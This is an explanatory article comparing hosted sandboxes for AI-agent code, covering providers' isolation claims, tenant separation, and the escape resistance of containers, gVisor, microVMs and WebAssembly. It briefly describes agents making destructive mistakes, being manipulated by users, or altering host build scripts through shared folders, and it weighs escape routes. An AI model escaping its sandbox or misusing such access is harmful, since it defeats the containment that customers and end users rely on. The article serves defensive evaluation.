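# Hosted Sandboxes for AI Agents: Comparing and Verifying Providers' Isolation Claims

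## What a hosted sandbox for AI agents is and who sells one

A hosted sandbox is an environment on a provider's machines where an AI agent's code runs apart from other code. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, often by writing and running code. The agent's builder starts, uses and stops the sandbox over the internet through an API (application programming interface), which is a set of commands. Start-ups began selling hosted sandboxes in 2023, and by late 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare sold them too.

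When the start-up Modal put its sandboxes on general sale, it named Quora among the companies using them (Modal, 2025). Quora runs a chat platform called Poe, whose bots can write code, and that code runs in Modal's sandboxes. Modal is the provider, Quora is the customer, and a person chatting on Poe is the end user.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose that person asks a bot to encode a message with a Caesar cipher. The model replies with a few lines of Python as text. Quora's program has to run them somewhere, so it calls the provider's API. In Modal's published sample, the exchange with the API takes four commands: create a sandbox, run a program in it, read the program's printed output, and terminate the sandbox.

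The "create" command goes to the control plane, the provider's shared services that create, schedule, connect and delete sandboxes. The control plane checks that the caller has a valid key, finds a host with enough room and starts a sandbox there. A host is a physical or virtual machine that runs several sandboxes.

Starting each sandbox from scratch would be slow, so providers prepare in advance. *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, the AWS post that introduced Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026, describes one way to do this. The customer uploads an application with instructions for installing it. AWS follows the instructions once, lets the application start, and takes a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the sandbox's disk and (in this case) its memory. Every later sandbox resumes from that copy with the application already running. For each sandbox, the customer receives an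 identifier and a web address, and must attach a short-lived token to every request it sends to that address.

Once the code is running, it can do arithmetic unaided, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, claim more memory or reach the network. It makes a system call, and the kernel either does the job or returns an error. Most of what a hostile program could do to its surroundings therefore passes through system calls, so much of the sandbox's isolation depends on which kernel handles them. Some products use the host's kernel, which other sandboxes may also use, and others give each sandbox its own.

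The API returns the output to Quora's program, which shows it to the end user or passes it to the model, which uses it to write the next piece of code. This cycle may repeat many times in one task.

Afterwards the customer destroys the sandbox or pauses it. In AWS's example, a sandbox that receives no traffic for 15 minutes is suspended, and AWS stores its memory and disk. The next request restores it, and it can run for up to eight hours in total. Modal lets a customer save the file system and start several new sandboxes from that copy. A snapshot can remain after the original sandbox is destroyed, along with any data the end user put there, so it is worth checking what a provider's documentation means by "destroyed".

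### Why builders rent, and why strangers share a machine

If Quora ran the code on its own servers, it could put whatever else those servers hold at risk. Modal's older product, Functions, runs code that the customer wrote and lets it use the customer's stored passwords, storage volumes and other functions. This is reasonable for code that somebody has vouched for. But Modal points out that an agent may make a destructive mistake, or a malicious user may persuade it to do something worse. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026), from Google Cloud, describes the same risk to the application that called the model, its data, and its cloud credentials.

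A customer could solve that by building a separate set of machines, but AWS lists several obstacles. Ordinary virtual machines isolate well but take minutes to start. Containers (groups of processes that have their own view of files and network but share the host's kernel) start in seconds but need a lot of custom hardening before anyone should trust them with unknown code. Services that run short functions on demand work well for a quick request and reply, but poorly for a session that has to keep its state for hours. To get speed, isolation and saved state together, the customer has to build virtualization infrastructure, which takes rare skills and is unrelated to the customer's own product. AWS has a commercial interest in this argument, but the volumes involved make it plausible. E2B reports that Rogo, which builds agents for financial institutions, runs 10,000 to 15,000 sandboxes at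 once.

Not everyone favors renting a sandbox. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer who blogs as akingscote (2026) thinks off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, but that anyone evaluating models' hacking abilities should build the whole system, because nothing else is likely to give enough control. Such evaluations are unusually dangerous. An agent that draws charts from spreadsheets is less dangerous, but the firm running it still has to find out what it is relying on.

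Providers put many customers on one host because a single customer would leave most of the machine unused. Lambda, Amazon's service for running functions, originally gave each customer dedicated EC2 instances, which are rented virtual servers, according to AWS's announcement of Firecracker. Firecracker is software for running microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down so that they start fast and many fit on one host.

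Sharing a host among customers leaves less of its capacity idle. Suppose a host has 64 processor cores, enough for 32 two-core sandboxes running at full load. If one customer has the whole host but needs only three sandboxes, 58 cores are unused. Agents also seldom run at full load. Modal's *Best Sandbox Infrastructure for Multi-Tenant AI Apps in 2026*, a marketing page but sensible on this point, describes one tenant's agent sitting idle while it waits for a model's reply and another's running a heavy build. If each sandbox is busy a tenth of the time, the 64 cores could in principle serve about 320 sandboxes, though memory limits and the capacity the provider reserves for busy periods would reduce that number. A shared host is also already running, so a new sandbox need not wait for a server to boot.

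The drawback is that a stranger's code, possibly hostile, may run on the same machine as Quora's. Each party sharing the infrastructure is a tenant, whose code and data the provider has to keep separate from every other tenant's. An isolation claim is a provider's statement that one tenant's code cannot read, reach or affect anything belonging to another.

AWS says Lambda MicroVMs run sessions with "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users". The kernel claim is precise, but "no shared resources" cannot be literally true if several microVMs run on one physical machine, as they usually do with Firecracker, because they then share its processor and memory chips. AWS presumably means only resources that one user's code could access.

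### The market from 2023 to the end of 2026

None of the three best-known specialists set out to sell sandboxes for agents. E2B says Vasek Mlejnsky and Tomas Valenta founded it in 2023. They had been working on a developer tool called Devbook. After connecting an agent to Devbook's sandbox technology, they decided the sandbox was more useful than the agent, and they released their first software kit the same year. In an undated interview on the website of Decibel, an E2B investor, Mlejnsky said the company had grown from 20,000 sandboxes in April to 2 million in September.

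Modal already rented out computing power when, according to Modal (2026), it saw users running AI-generated code on its platform in 2023. It built a separate product for them, kept it in beta for about a year, and opened it to everyone on 21 January 2025. Modal wrote in May 2026 that the real surge in demand took two years to come.

Daytona changed course later and more sharply. Its founders had launched Codeanywhere, an early browser-based code editor, in 2009, and Daytona began as software that large companies installed themselves to give every programmer an identical working environment. Daytona says that companies trying to run agents on ordinary cloud servers kept having problems with security, speed and saved state. In December 2024 it refocused its core platform on agents, and three of its staff built the first prototype on New Year's Eve. This origin may be worth remembering when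 reading Daytona's documentation, because the people sharing a machine in a self-hosted tool would normally have been colleagues, while a hosted service has to keep strangers apart. *Daytona raises $24M Series A to build agent-native compute infrastructure* (Tech.eu, 6 February 2026) reported the company's new funding.

Among the larger platforms Microsoft moved early, putting its Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions into public preview in May 2024. On 26 June 2025, as Willison (2025) noted that day, the network company Cloudflare and the web-hosting company Vercel both brought out libraries for running code in a sandbox. A year later the pace picked up:

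- On 22 June 2026 AWS (2026) announced Lambda MicroVMs, with a separate environment for each user or job. InfoQ (2026) judged that a comparison across the biggest clouds was now complete, since Microsoft's Azure had its Container Apps dynamic sessions and Google had an Agent Sandbox for its Kubernetes service.
- On 9 July 2026 Google Cloud described sandboxes inside Cloud Run, its service for running containers.
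- On 26 August 2026 Docker (2026), the company that made containers popular, released the first version of its Agentic Platform, which runs coding agents in isolated cloud sandboxes. In September came InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), on sandboxes that developers can move between their own machines and Docker's.
- On 9 November 2026 AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, the date given by Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*. These run on virtual servers the customer already rents.

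The companies report high usage. E2B reports more than three billion sandbox starts on a customer page whose newest entry is dated 10 November 2026. It says it passed one billion in June and two billion in October, which is very roughly eight million starts a day over the summer. Modal reported more than one billion on 21 May 2026 and three billion as of October.

These figures go out of date within weeks. E2B's page for enterprise buyers still says "more than one billion", and Modal's comparison page lists one billion for E2B and three billion for Modal, although E2B says it reached its second billion in October as well. A reader who took both numbers from Modal's page would think Modal was three times the size of E2B.

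These totals count starts, so a sandbox that runs for half a second to add two numbers counts the same as one that works all afternoon. They also don't show whether any sandbox contained what ran inside it. Forecasts are even rougher. In the essay explaining its change of course, written after a conference in early 2025, Daytona estimated that at least 164 trillion sandboxes a year would run as agents spread over the following three years. E2B and Modal together have reported about six billion since they began.

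### Three kinds of offer

The most useful way to sort these products when judging an isolation claim is by who operates the host, because that company configures and patches the host and can look inside it.

| Kind of offer | Examples, late 2026 | Who operates the host | Whose other code may be on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist's API | E2B Cloud, Modal, Daytona | The specialist, often on machines rented from a cloud platform | The specialist's other customers |
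| A cloud platform's managed service | AWS Lambda MicroVMs, Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, Cloudflare Sandboxes | The cloud platform | The platform's other customers |
| A runtime in the customer's own cluster | GKE Sandbox, AKS Pod Sandboxing, AWS Nitro Sandboxes | Usually the customer, on virtual machines rented from the platform | The customer's own other programs |

Specialists generally run their sandboxes on another company's hardware. E2B runs on Google's cloud, and Modal pools hardware from several clouds. A customer of either trusts the specialist's staff and software, as well as a cloud provider with which it has no contract for this purpose.

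Specialists also sell bring your own cloud (BYOC), in which the provider's software runs sandboxes inside the customer's own cloud account. In E2B's version, available on AWS and Google Cloud, the machines, storage and audit log sit in the customer's account, but E2B keeps the control plane and provisions, monitors and operates the cluster.

A managed service from a cloud platform involves no extra company. The customer calls an API and never sees the host. Docker's cloud sandboxes work the same way for the customer. Docker's *What's new* describes them as running on infrastructure that Docker manages, so Docker is the company to ask about the host, regardless of who owns the data center.

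Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads containers over a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine is called a node, and each small bundle of containers is called a pod. A sandbox runtime for Kubernetes is a component that the customer switches on to run chosen pods behind a stronger boundary than an ordinary container's. With Google's GKE Sandbox, the customer enables it for one pool of nodes and leaves at least one other pool without it for Google's own system programs, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*. Microsoft's equivalent lets a customer mix trusted and untrusted programs on the same cluster, according to The Stack.

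Here the other workloads on the node belong to the customer, who also does most of the upkeep. Some versions of these services, such as GKE's Autopilot, leave node maintenance to the platform. The customer still depends on the platform for the isolation boundary. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that the customer's virtual server launches and manages the Nitro Sandboxes and gives them some of its processor and memory. The sandboxes are separated by AWS's hypervisor, the software that uses processor features to run virtual machines, and the customer does not operate it.

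Some companies offer more than one sandbox product or way to deploy it. AWS sells Lambda MicroVMs and Nitro Sandboxes, Google has Cloud Run sandboxes and GKE Sandbox, and E2B offers its own cloud, bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC) deployment, and an open-source version that customers can host themselves. A security questionnaire sent to any of them should name the product and how the customer will deploy it, or the answers may describe a host the customer won't use.

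## Write down who must be kept apart from whom

Nobody can check a claim that a sandbox is "isolated" without knowing what it is isolated from. A buyer can make the claim testable by naming two parties and what must not pass between them, as in "client A's code cannot read client B's files".

For example, a firm might sell a data-analysis assistant to 40 client companies, some of which compete with each other. When a client's employee uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question, the model answers it by writing Python that runs in a hosted sandbox. Some clients have also given the firm a key to their online sales system so that the assistant can fetch fresh figures. The firm has one account with one provider and starts 600 sandboxes a day. The firm is the provider's customer, and the clients are the end users.

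### Four separations

The firm needs all of these:

- Sandbox from host. Code that the model wrote for one client must not gain access to the machine underneath.
- Customer from customer. The provider's other customers run code on the same hosts and call the same API, and none of them may read, reach or affect what belongs to the firm.
- End user from end user. Client A must not see client B's spreadsheets, although both clients' sandboxes belong to the same account.
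- Agent code from credentials and networks. Code in client A's sandbox must not read the firm's own passwords, connect to the firm's internal systems or send the spreadsheet to a stranger's server.

Code that takes over a host can probably read every sandbox on it, so an escape tends to end the separation both between customers and between end users. Data can also leak between customers without an escape. Daytona says that a key from one organization, its term for a customer's account, cannot be used to see another organization's resources. Yet before version 0.185.0 of its software, any logged-in user could receive another organization's live notifications, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54324*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. Daytona fixed the fault, which was in its shared services and not in the sandboxes.

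A strong boundary around a sandbox also doesn't protect what the customer puts inside it from the code running there. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises customers to assume that the code will use every file, credential and network connection it can reach. Providers do promise some limits on this access. Modal's *Networking and security* states that by default a Modal sandbox cannot accept incoming connections or use the customer's other Modal resources, and that the customer can restrict outgoing traffic with separate options.

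### An isolation claim in five parts

To check an isolation claim, a buyer needs to know who is separated from whom, by what mechanism, under which settings, with which exceptions and on what evidence. Providers rarely put all five in one place, so the buyer has to assemble them.

E2B puts each sandbox in a separate Firecracker microVM, according to E2B's *Security and compliance*, "so code from one customer cannot read or reach another's". That gives the parties and the mechanism. The settings and exceptions are in E2B's *Secured access* and E2B's *Restricting public access*. Put together, as of early December 2026, the claim comes out like this:

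| Part | E2B's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Who from whom | Code in one customer's sandbox, from the files, memory and services of another customer's sandboxes |
| Mechanism | A microVM with its own kernel for each sandbox, plus a block on traffic from any sandbox to private network addresses |
| Settings | Secure access on, which is the default from version 2.0.0 of E2B's software kit; public access off, which the customer has to choose |
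| Exceptions | If public access stays on, anyone who knows a sandbox's web address can contact the services inside it |
| Evidence | An auditor's SOC 2 Type II report and an independent penetration test, both available under a confidentiality agreement |

The original sentence uses "so" to join two separate claims. A separate microVM is a good reason to believe that one customer's code cannot *read* another's memory or files, but whether it can *reach* another's sandbox depends on the network. E2B blocks private addresses from outside the sandbox, and customers cannot turn that block off, which should close the internal route between neighbors. The public route is open by default to "anyone who knows the address", including a program in another customer's sandbox. On E2B's Code Interpreter sandboxes, which the firm might well pick for running Python, that program could run code and read files.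 E2B recommends turning public access off for customers who use these sandboxes only through its software kit. This takes one option in the command that creates the sandbox, but someone at the firm has to know to set it.

The evidence also covers less than the claim. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's view of whether a company's stated controls operated effectively over a period, and E2B itself points out that SOC 2 does not certify a product. If a row is still empty after a buyer has read the documentation, the buyer can ask the provider about it.

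### End users who share one account

Providers mostly promise to separate customers from each other, because customers are the parties they can tell apart. A provider issues keys to the firm and bills it, but has no list of the firm's clients, and all 600 requests a day arrive under the same account. If the clients use the assistant equally, for any one sandbox, 585 of the other 599 started that day belong to a different client, and a promise about "other customers" doesn't cover them.

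New Zealand's GCSB, the intelligence agency that publishes the government's information security manual, expects a public cloud service to isolate customers strictly from each other and from the provider's management systems. It also expects a defined division of security responsibilities, and says government agencies always remain accountable for their own information.

The boundary around each sandbox still helps the firm. E2B gives every sandbox its own microVM, whoever owns it, and Daytona's *Isolation* promises that code in any sandbox cannot read another sandbox's files or memory. If each client has its own sandboxes, that boundary also separates clients. The rest is up to the firm, which decides who gets which sandbox, who holds the keys and what storage to attach.

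Cloudflare warns that all processes in one of its containers can read the same files. If the firm saved money by using one sandbox for client A in the morning and client B in the afternoon, B's code could read any files A's code had left behind.

Sending a client to the wrong sandbox has the same effect. The standard version of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service for hosting agents, gives each session a microVM. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for the microVM's isolation and the customer responsible for matching sessions to users. The customer's program sends a session ID with each request. The service checks the ID's format but not whether the session belongs to the caller, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*. If the firm's program accepted an ID straight from a client's browser, one client could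 end up in another's session.

AWS offers two remedies. The firm can keep its own record of which session belongs to which client and look up the session ID after the client logs in. Or it can call the service under a separate AWS identity for each client, with permissions limiting what each identity may call. AWS considers separate identities the strongest control and recommends them for high-security uses. The firm can manage forty identities, but a consumer product with a million users would probably have to rely on the lookup.

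Daytona's documentation, as of early December 2026, describes a feature that seems to suit the firm's needs. A customer can use a main key to issue "child" keys with narrower permissions, and Daytona suggests that an application give each tenant a key "limited to its own operations". Customers have to ask Daytona to enable this feature. A reader could easily conclude that client A's key would give access only to client A's sandboxes.

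The permissions on a Daytona API key restrict kinds of operation, such as creating or deleting sandboxes, according to Daytona's *API Keys*. Any valid key, even one created with no permissions, can run programs and read or write files in every running sandbox in its organization. A key that can create sandboxes can also attach any of the organization's stored secrets to them. Every member of the organization can also get into every running sandbox, whatever their role, according to Daytona's *Organizations*. Daytona writes that the organization "is the trust boundary for sandbox compute".

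So the firm should never give a client one of these keys. It can keep them all on its own servers and make every call on the clients' behalf, but then the separation depends on its own code being correct. Or it can open a Daytona organization for each client, so that Daytona enforces the boundary even if the firm leaks one client's key, but it must then manage 40 sets of keys and usage limits. The first option is probably enough for ordinary sales figures, while separate organizations seem worth the extra work for direct competitors or medical records.

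**Storage.** A client's files usually have to outlast the sandbox. Daytona keeps them on volumes, shared storage that a customer can attach to many sandboxes. It recommends using one volume for all clients and giving each client a folder, called a subpath. If a sandbox starts with client A's subpath, that folder appears as the whole volume, and code in the sandbox cannot move up from it to client B's.

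The protection depends on the firm naming the subpath each time it creates a sandbox. If its program leaves the subpath out, the sandbox gets the entire volume, with all 40 clients' files. Daytona's *Volumes* notes that the company's Java kit and command-line tool do not offer a subpath option, so a firm using either has to call the API directly.

Daytona recommends the shared volume partly because an organization can have only 100 volumes. Forty clients could each have their own volume within that limit, and a second set for testing would bring the total to 80. If a program omitted the subpath, a client with a separate volume would see only its own files. Looking up the wrong volume would still expose another client's data, so the firm has to get the lookup right either way.

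### Resold sandboxes

Some companies that offer hosted sandboxes rent them from another provider. Dreadnode, whose platform runs and evaluates AI agents, puts each hosted sandbox in an E2B microVM, according to its *Sandbox isolation and network access*. E2B runs on Google's cloud, so a Dreadnode user relies on claims by three companies.

A promise to keep customers apart may not protect users further down this chain. Dreadnode is a single E2B customer, so E2B's statement that one customer's code cannot reach another's does not cover two Dreadnode users, who are both E2B's end users. The separate microVMs and Dreadnode's own precautions protect those users from each other. Dreadnode never puts its E2B key inside a sandbox, and it checks a user's organization, workspace access and ownership before letting that user operate a sandbox.

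Dreadnode describes how responsibilities are divided. E2B provides the microVMs and enforces the network rules that Dreadnode writes. Dreadnode also authorizes users and issues credentials. The user chooses which data and secrets go into the sandbox, protects any service that runs there, and declares which network destinations the work needs.

The same document warns anyone running untrusted code that "compute isolation does not imply network isolation". Dreadnode lists memory, processes and local files as isolated between sandboxes, and public network services as not isolated. Unless the user declares a list of destinations, an agent in an ordinary Dreadnode sandbox can reach the public internet and send data, such as a client's spreadsheet, to outside servers, even if it runs in a microVM that other sandboxes can't read. Dreadnode's evaluation sandboxes, which test agents on set tasks,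 have tighter rules.

A reseller may also leave out settings that its supplier offers. E2B lets its customers require a token from anyone who connects to a sandbox's public address. Dreadnode uses that control for its evaluation tasks but does not let its own users configure it. A Dreadnode buyer who read only E2B's documentation would wrongly expect to be able to configure it. It is safer to fill in the five parts separately for each company in the chain, and to ask the reseller which of its supplier's audit reports it can share.

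### Requirements for the firm with 40 clients

AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* gives a method for builders of agents that serve many tenants: find every point where a request can get at a resource, and ask whether it could cross from one tenant to another there. In the data-analysis assistant, that can happen when the firm's program picks a sandbox, attaches files, supplies a sales-system key, opens a network connection or resumes a snapshot. With the provider's own duties added, the requirements are these:

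| | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code in a sandbox cannot gain access to the host or to another sandbox. | Provider |
| 2 | No other customer can read, reach or affect the firm's sandboxes, volumes or snapshots, whether through the host or the control plane. | Provider |
| 3 | Each sandbox serves one client, and nothing in it survives its destruction except files the firm chose to save. | Firm assigns and destroys; provider deletes |
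| 4 | The provider's keys stay on the firm's servers, which choose the sandbox from the client's login and never from an ID the browser supplies. | Firm |
| 5 | A sandbox can open only its own client's files, and the firm never resumes one client's snapshot for another. | Firm selects; provider enforces the limits of what the firm attached |
| 6 | Code can use its own client's sales-system key but cannot read it, and has no access to other clients' keys or the firm's own. | Firm selects; provider hides the key, if it offers that |
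| 7 | A sandbox can contact only its client's sales system and an approved source of Python packages, and nobody can connect to it without a token. | Firm sets the rules; provider enforces them |
| 8 | One client cannot use up the account's allowance of sandboxes. | Firm |

Daytona has a feature that would meet the first half of requirement 6. The sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key only for requests to approved addresses. The firm has to list the approved addresses for each key. Without a list, Daytona swaps in the real key for requests to any address, and the code could obtain it.

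Requirement 8 is easy to miss because violating it doesn't leak anyone's data. A faulty loop at one client could start hundreds of sandboxes in a few minutes, making the assistant unavailable to the other 39 clients. The provider would see one customer using its own allowance. AWS suggests limiting each tenant's requests as they enter the system, before the agent does any work.

The shared requirements need the most care, since each side may assume the other has dealt with them. The firm can describe its own half in the same five parts it asks of a provider. For requirement 5 on Daytona, the firm would claim that client A's sandboxes cannot open client B's stored files, because each sandbox gets only its own client's volume. This assumes that the firm's program looks up the right volume. As an exception, anyone who holds a key to the organization can read the files through a running sandbox.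 Daytona's documentation is evidence of how volumes behave, but only the firm can show that its program picks the right one. It could put a marker file in client B's volume and check that a sandbox started for client A cannot find it.

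## Identify the isolation mechanism behind the claim

Providers often give the mechanism in a five-part isolation claim as a single term: container, gVisor, microVM, or a language runtime such as WebAssembly. The mechanism determines which program handles the sandboxed code's requests, and so what an attacker has to break.

Opening a file shows the difference. Suppose an employee of client A has uploaded sales.csv to the data-analysis assistant, and the model's Python code begins by opening it. On Linux, Python does this with a system call that specifies the file's path and requests read access.

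### In a container, the host's kernel opens the file

The host's kernel receives the call directly, as it does calls from every other container on the machine. Three kernel features keep the containers apart. Namespaces give each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections, so the kernel looks for sales.csv only among the files of client A's container. Control groups cap the memory and processor time the container can use. A filter called seccomp rejects certain system calls. The kernel then finds the file on disk and returns a number that Python uses to read the file.

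The filter has to allow many system calls, because the container's programs rely entirely on the host's kernel. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reported that Docker's default filter blocked only 44 of about 350 system calls. The filter was still permissive in May 2026, when *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products that customers can install themselves, counted 361 calls that Docker allows unconditionally.

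An attacker therefore needs one usable flaw to escape to the host or another sandbox, either in the part of the shared kernel that the filter leaves open or in the program that sets up the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws published in the two years to May 2026, though only those that an ordinary program can trigger matter here.

In return, containers use very little extra memory, run almost any Linux program, and can use a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) through the host's driver.

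### With gVisor, a substitute kernel opens it

gVisor is an open-source program from Google that does a kernel's job for one sandbox. Its main component, the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary process but contains a rewritten version of much of Linux, with its own file systems, network code and process list. When Python asks to open sales.csv, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry looks up the path. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry can finish the job alone. If it is on the host's disk, the Sentry asks a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privilege. In the version that Anjali and colleagues studied, even an attacker who controlled the Sentry could not read or write the host's files directly.

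The Sentry still relies on the host's kernel for memory and network traffic, among other things, but a strict seccomp filter limits the calls it can make. According to gVisor's documentation, no system call from the sandboxed code passes through to the host. When the code requests its process ID, for example, the Sentry returns it from its own list without making a host call. An attacker would need a flaw in the Sentry, and then another in the host's kernel that the Sentry's permitted calls can trigger. A flaw in the Gofer might give more direct access to the files it serves.

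gVisor's main drawback is compatibility, since a program can use only the kernel features that gVisor's developers have rewritten. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that programs relying on io_uring, a fast Linux interface for reading and writing, get an error. Some work is also slower. In 2020, Anjali and colleagues measured 0.8 gigabits per second through gVisor's network code over a 10-gigabit link, while Firecracker kept up with plain Linux. As of early December 2026, Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists a start time of under 200 milliseconds and low base memory use that grows with the workload.

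GPUs weaken the boundary because a program that uses one has to send commands to the manufacturer's driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel. Google supports sandboxed GPU use only on certain models and only for programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. It warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver, and advises customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. A buyer who needs GPUs should therefore ask about their isolation separately.

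### In a microVM, the sandbox's own kernel opens it

A microVM contains a complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which opens sales.csv without passing the file's name to the host's kernel. The guest kernel looks up the name on a virtual disk. Firecracker, a process on the host, emulates this disk and stores its contents in a host file. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs, and Firecracker reads them from the host file and passes them to the guest. Both the guest kernel and Firecracker rely on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualization features.

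An attacker who takes over the guest kernel gains little, because that kernel serves only client A's sandbox. Some products even give the agent administrator rights inside the microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* says the agent has these rights in the sandboxes Docker runs on a developer's own computer, and that the hypervisor is the boundary that matters.

To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in KVM or in the software that emulates the devices. With Firecracker, a flaw in an emulated device is usually not enough by itself, because a helper program called the jailer starts each Firecracker process without administrator rights and with a restricted view of the host, and a seccomp filter limits the system calls the process can make.

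A shared folder bypasses the sandbox's isolation. In Docker's local sandboxes, a developer can give the agent write access to a project folder on the host. The agent could then alter a build script there, which the developer might later run outside the sandbox. Hosted sandboxes have a similar weakness when a customer attaches a storage volume that other programs also use.

Estimates of memory overhead vary because people count different things. Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* puts Firecracker's own overhead below 5 MiB per microVM, before the guest uses any memory. Google Cloud, whose microVMs use Cloud Hypervisor instead of Firecracker, reports a fixed overhead of 130 MiB and a quarter of a processor core for each pod, with a start time of one to two seconds. If the firm with 40 clients ran 50 such sandboxes at once, the overhead would be about 6.3 GiB of memory and 12.5 cores.

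MicroVMs offer good compatibility because the guest runs real Linux. Google recommends them for programs that expect a full kernel or make large numbers of small system calls. Google's microVMs do not support GPUs, but virtual machines in general can take control of a whole GPU, so buyers should check GPU support for each product.

### In a language runtime, the code may have no way to ask

V8 is Google's engine for running JavaScript, and an isolate is one of many separate compartments that V8 can keep inside a single process. WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled programs. Code in an isolate or in WebAssembly cannot make system calls and can only use functions that the runtime supplies. If the operator supplies no function for files, client A's code has no way to request sales.csv. If there is such a function, the runtime checks whether the request is allowed and, if it is, makes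 the system call itself.

This lets an operator pack tenants densely. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports that Cloudflare Workers, a service for small web programs, runs several thousand programs from up to 2,000 tenants in one process. Cloudflare's sandboxes are a separate product and use containers. Akamai sells a WebAssembly sandbox specifically for agents and the code they write.

Programs running in one process share its memory, the runtime and the kernel. A single flaw in the runtime, such as a compiler that omits a safety check, could let one program read another's data without escaping to the host. Some operators therefore add further barriers around the process.

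WebAssembly sandboxes use the least memory of all the mechanisms but have the worst compatibility, because they can't run ordinary Linux programs. The firm would need a version of Python built for WebAssembly, along with WebAssembly builds of every compiled package the model might import. The code could use a GPU only if the runtime supplied a function for it. These sandboxes suit short scripts with predictable needs better than open-ended data analysis.

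### Is a microVM stronger than gVisor?

People often rank the mechanisms, from weakest to strongest, as container, gVisor and microVM. Containers are the weakest because a single kernel flaw can be enough to let code escape. The order of gVisor and microVMs is less certain.

gVisor's developers make two arguments. They wrote the Sentry in Go, a memory-safe language, meaning one that stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has set aside. They describe errors of this kind as the largest class of flaws in a typical virtual machine, where the inner kernel is Linux. They also argue that an attacker has to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

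The comparison with the inner kernel is a little unfair to microVMs, because AWS designed Firecracker on the assumption that an attacker already controls the guest kernel. So the barrier is the hypervisor and the emulated devices. In *Firecracker*, the AWS paper on the design, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) argued that virtualization moves the critical interface to "a boundary supported in hardware and comparatively simpler software". A blog summary of the paper, also called *Firecracker* (2020), puts the program at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, whereas the Sentry already imitated 237 Linux system calls in 2019.

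Both arguments are about design, and neither shows how many mistakes the programmers made. Two studies offer some evidence on how the designs work in practice. The rows for 2020 come from Anjali and colleagues, and the rest from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

| Measurement | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls allowed to the host's kernel, 2020 | All but 44 of about 350 | 53, or 68 with the host's network code | 36 |
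| Lines of host kernel code run, 2020 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| System calls allowed to the host's kernel, May 2026 | No filter, in Daytona's self-hosted version | 84 | 55 |
| Host details visible inside, out of 28 checked, May 2026 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Published flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Of those, flaws that could help an escape | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Anjali and colleagues were surprised by how much of the host's kernel code gVisor ran. They ran four simple workloads (calculation, networking, memory and file writing) for ten minutes each and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once. Linux with no isolation ran 63,163 lines. gVisor ran slightly more than a container because its Sentry still relies on the host for the underlying memory, disk and network, and both gVisor and the container trigger extra checks. In the file test, both also used the host's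 code for layering one file system over another. Firecracker used none of that code because its guest kernel handles directories itself.

Counting each line once does not measure how often it ran. In the memory test, the container called one central kernel function more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. The workloads were harmless, so the counts do not show which lines an attacker could influence. A line of kernel code is probably less exposed when the Sentry chooses the inputs than when hostile code does. Anjali and colleagues say that such tests give only a hint about security, and all the software they tested has changed since 2020.

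Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested newer versions on a single physical server. They also counted how many of 14 kernel features used in past attacks the sandboxed code could reach: 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B's self-hosted version, and 11 in both Daytona's self-hosted version and a microVM product called microsandbox. These scores are hard to compare because the features can be in different kernels. Code in microsandbox reaches them in its own guest kernel, whereas code in Daytona reaches them in the host's kernel, so the risks are very different even though both products score 11.

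The record of published flaws favors gVisor, but the numbers are very small. Both Firecracker flaws date from 2026. One was a memory error in an emulated device, despite Rust's protections, and the other was in the jailer. AWS released a fix for each on the day it announced the flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that neither has led to a demonstrated takeover of a host. Cloud Hypervisor's first published escape-class flaw came in May 2026, with a fix the same day.

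A low count of published flaws can also mean that few people have looked for them. libkrun, the software beneath microsandbox, had no published flaws, but it had no public fuzzing either. Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program many unusual inputs. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing, while Firecracker's public code has none, though AWS may well do it internally. Google also tends to fix gVisor flaws months before publishing them, and probably never publishes some.

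Andronchik and Lokhmakov rate gVisor as the only one of the five products that meets their standard for escape resistance without reservations. They assume one company is running untrusted code on its own machines, so their rating does not cover separation between a provider's customers. The evidence still supports ranking containers last for running strangers' code. A buyer can reasonably choose between gVisor and a microVM based on compatibility and GPU needs, provided the provider keeps the software patched.

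### Side channels between neighbors

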